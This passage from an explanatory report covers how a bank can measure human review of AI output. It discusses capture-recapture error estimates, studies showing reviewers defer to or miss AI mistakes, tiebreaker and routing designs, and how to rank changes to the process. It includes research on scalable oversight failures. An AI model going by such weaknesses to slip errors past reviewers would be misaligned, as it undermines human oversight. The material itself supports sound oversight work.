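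Two reviewers' lists can also provide an estimate of the errors that neither found. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, explained the method with two people reading the same proofs. Suppose there are M errors, and the readers notice any given error with probabilities p and q. If they work independently, the first should find about Mp errors, the second about Mq, and both should find about Mpq of the same ones. Calling the actual counts A, B and C gives:

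estimated total = A × B ÷ C

This works because Mp × Mq ÷ Mpq = M. Together the readers found A + B − C different errors, and subtracting that from the estimated total estimates the number they both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch a second time.

Suppose a report has 20 errors. One analyst finds 12, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, so together they have found 14. The formula gives an estimate of 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15 errors in total, so the bank would think that one remained when there were actually six.

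Independent analysts with these catch rates would have shared about six errors, giving the correct estimate of 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The two extra shared errors reduced the estimate to 15. If the AI's answer causes both analysts to miss the same mistakes, the calculation leaves those mistakes out, and the agreement between the two lists makes the report appear to have fewer errors than it does.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) tested how well such estimates help software teams decide whether to inspect a document again. In simulations of 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, a variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman worked best. This variant adds one to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result. It corrects for small samples and still gives an answer when the lists have no items in common,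 but it can't correct for shared blind spots. In the example, it gives 14.9.

The mistake could easily change the bank's decision. If the bank repeats any review that catches less than 80% of the errors, it would accept this one based on the estimated 14 out of 15 (93%), even though the review actually caught 14 out of 20 (70%) and should be repeated.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates from real inspections with the actual number of defects in the requirements documents. These estimates also tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommended a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

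The estimate can also be too high when two analysts divide the work, as in the earlier example of split scopes. If each catches 24 of the 30 errors in her own area and 6 of the 30 in the other's, each finds 30 errors, and about 10 of these are found by both. The formula then gives about 94 errors when there are only 60. The bank should therefore use the formula only for analysts with the same instructions and treat the result as a probable minimum.

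Adding reviewers does not remove the underlying problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, made by people and language models, about which studies to include in a literature review. Of the 316 studies that belonged in the review, seven appeared in only one set. The researchers could not tell how many suitable studies all the original screeners had rejected, because they confirmed the suitability only of studies that at least one screener had kept.

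To find errors that every analyst missed, the bank has to recheck approved claims. If 4.7% of them are wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 14 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 3% and 8%. The person checking should work from the accounts without seeing the AI's confidence or the analysts' decisions.

### Does review beat accepting the AI's answer?

Accepting every AI answer takes no time, so a review process should at least produce better results than that. If a reviewer can replace the AI's answer with her own, she improves accuracy only when:

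share of AI answers that are wrong × share of those she corrects > share that are right × share of those she spoils

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer improves the results only if she corrects wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she spoils right ones. The threshold rises to nine times at 90% accuracy and 49 times at 98%. A reviewer who improves the results can therefore start making them worse when the bank installs a more accurate model.

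Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared reviewing an AI's answers with simply accepting them in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight means methods that let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. In the first of two studies, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's direct answer was right for three of the four. Participants gave their own answer, questioned the AI, and then answered again. They typically spent seven minutes per question.

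Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done significantly better by copying it. They ended up right in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong, but their overall score implies that they ended up wrong in about 100 (about 18%) of the 576 cases where it was right. The first rate was roughly twice the second, but it needed to be three times as high to match the AI's accuracy, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants did not catch all of those errors themselves.

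Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. It did make people less deferential, as the odds they gave to the AI's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. In an exploratory analysis, people who read the arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong. A bank worried mainly about the AI's mistakes might find that useful, but it would need to run its own test, because these participants also gave less accurate probabilities overall.

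### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people much more opportunity to catch errors. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without generative AI. One group also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

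Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, not a significant difference. If everyone took the suggested 20 minutes per question, the participants spent about 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The lists may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

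Participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's statements. That would be the same mistake as taking the "12%" on the division's page as proof of the group's growth.

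The design can't confirm this explanation, because both groups saw the AI's answer before they began. Some of the increase may instead have come from misleading sources that would have persuaded anybody. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

Ten other people searched the web without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so these results mainly suggest that reviewers differ greatly in how well they research.

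In a more encouraging earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy loses its value as models become able to answer nearly every question their reviewers can.

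### Independent judgements and a tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose having the first reviewer and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this by combining people's unaided judgements from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as cancer diagnosis and spotting fake videos. On average, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

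The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The tiebreaker method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so in every 100 cases the method gained about eight correct answers where the AI was right and lost about three where it was wrong. If accepting an AI error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, advice would be the better choice. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

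### Sending doubtful items to people

Another option is to accept most AI answers and send people only those the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without specialist knowledge. The questions covered science, facts, long documents and deceptive behaviour. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

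The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the tests of deception, confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is worrying if a company hopes to use it to decide when people should check for dangerous behaviour.

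Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had got wrong. Seeing the AI's answers mostly led people to adopt correct ones, and there was no clear sign that it helped them catch mistakes.

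These comparisons depend on the model. Recchia and colleagues' second study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the first used GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-5-mini is newer, but small. A stronger model would make fewer errors, and they would probably be harder for a person to recognise. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, scientists rated 60% of the criticisms from a reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The bank should therefore compare its review process with simply accepting the AI's output again whenever it changes its AI system.

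### From test participants to professionals

Most participants in these studies lacked specialist knowledge. A credit analyst knows how to read accounts and can look up the figures, so she should be much better than an online worker at recognising a false claim about revenue. Berger and colleagues found that skill also matters when choosing a process. Their tiebreaker method beat AI advice by 8 points when the first reviewer was among the weakest third, but by only 1.9 points when she was among the strongest.

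Expertise doesn't remove anchoring and framing effects. Experienced radiologists missed a large breast mass while counting lung nodules, and pathologists moved their own estimates towards wrong ones from an AI. Results from online workers are therefore a reasonable guide to what might go wrong in an office, though not to how often it will.

Planted errors cause a different problem, because their mix seldom matches the mix of natural ones. Suppose the bank's analysts catch 80% of wrong figures and 30% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55%. If four-fifths of the AI's natural errors are omissions, the real catch rate is:

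0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

The bank would then let through 60 errors out of 100 instead of the expected 45. It can correct the estimate by finding out how common each kind of error is from the recheck of approved claims and the errors its analysts flag. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, make a similar point about capture-recapture, which researchers had mostly tested on documents with a known number of defects.

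Finding natural errors takes a lot of expert time. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. A modest recheck every few months is therefore more realistic than a full one.

### Choosing what to change first

The bank should begin with the two-group test of the joint effect, which compares its current review with one free of the suspected influences. If the catch rates are close, changing the screen or instructions will achieve little, and the money would be better spent on training or a better AI system. If the gap is large, the bank can test individual changes and rank them by:

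errors prevented per hour = extra errors caught ÷ (extra review time + time spent on extra false alarms)

The table applies this to 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, with a current catch rate of 30%. The gains in the first three rows come from the factorial example, and the other figures are invented.

| Change | Extra errors caught | Extra hours | Errors prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the scope instruction | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
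| Hide the AI's figure at first | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Do both | 30 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Add a second analyst with the same screen | 12 | 45 | 0.3 |

The scope instruction should come first. If a missed error creates an hour of work for the bank on average, hiding the AI's figure does not look worthwhile at this stage. But once the scope is right, hiding the figure prevents another 15 errors instead of 10, or 1.25 per hour, which makes it worthwhile. The bank should recalculate the ranking after every change.

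Some changes take almost no time, such as removing a misleading description of the AI's accuracy or moving the most damaging claims to the top of the list. The bank can try these before any that slow its analysts down, as long as it tests them too. It should also weight errors by how serious they are, because an instruction that helps analysts catch ten rounding mistakes may be worth less than one that helps them catch one hidden lawsuit.

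For the retest, the bank should randomly give the new version to half of its analysts and keep the old one for the rest. If it only compared this month with last month, it could mistake an easier batch of reports for an improvement. Both groups need fresh planted errors in the same proportions, including kinds the change was not meant to address. If analysts' measured catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 32 analysts would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 points.

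If a bank tries several changes and picks the one with the best result, the gain will probably be smaller when it retests that change, because the best result tends to be partly luck. The bank should use the retest figure to decide whether to keep the change, then measure again after a few months and after each update to the AI.
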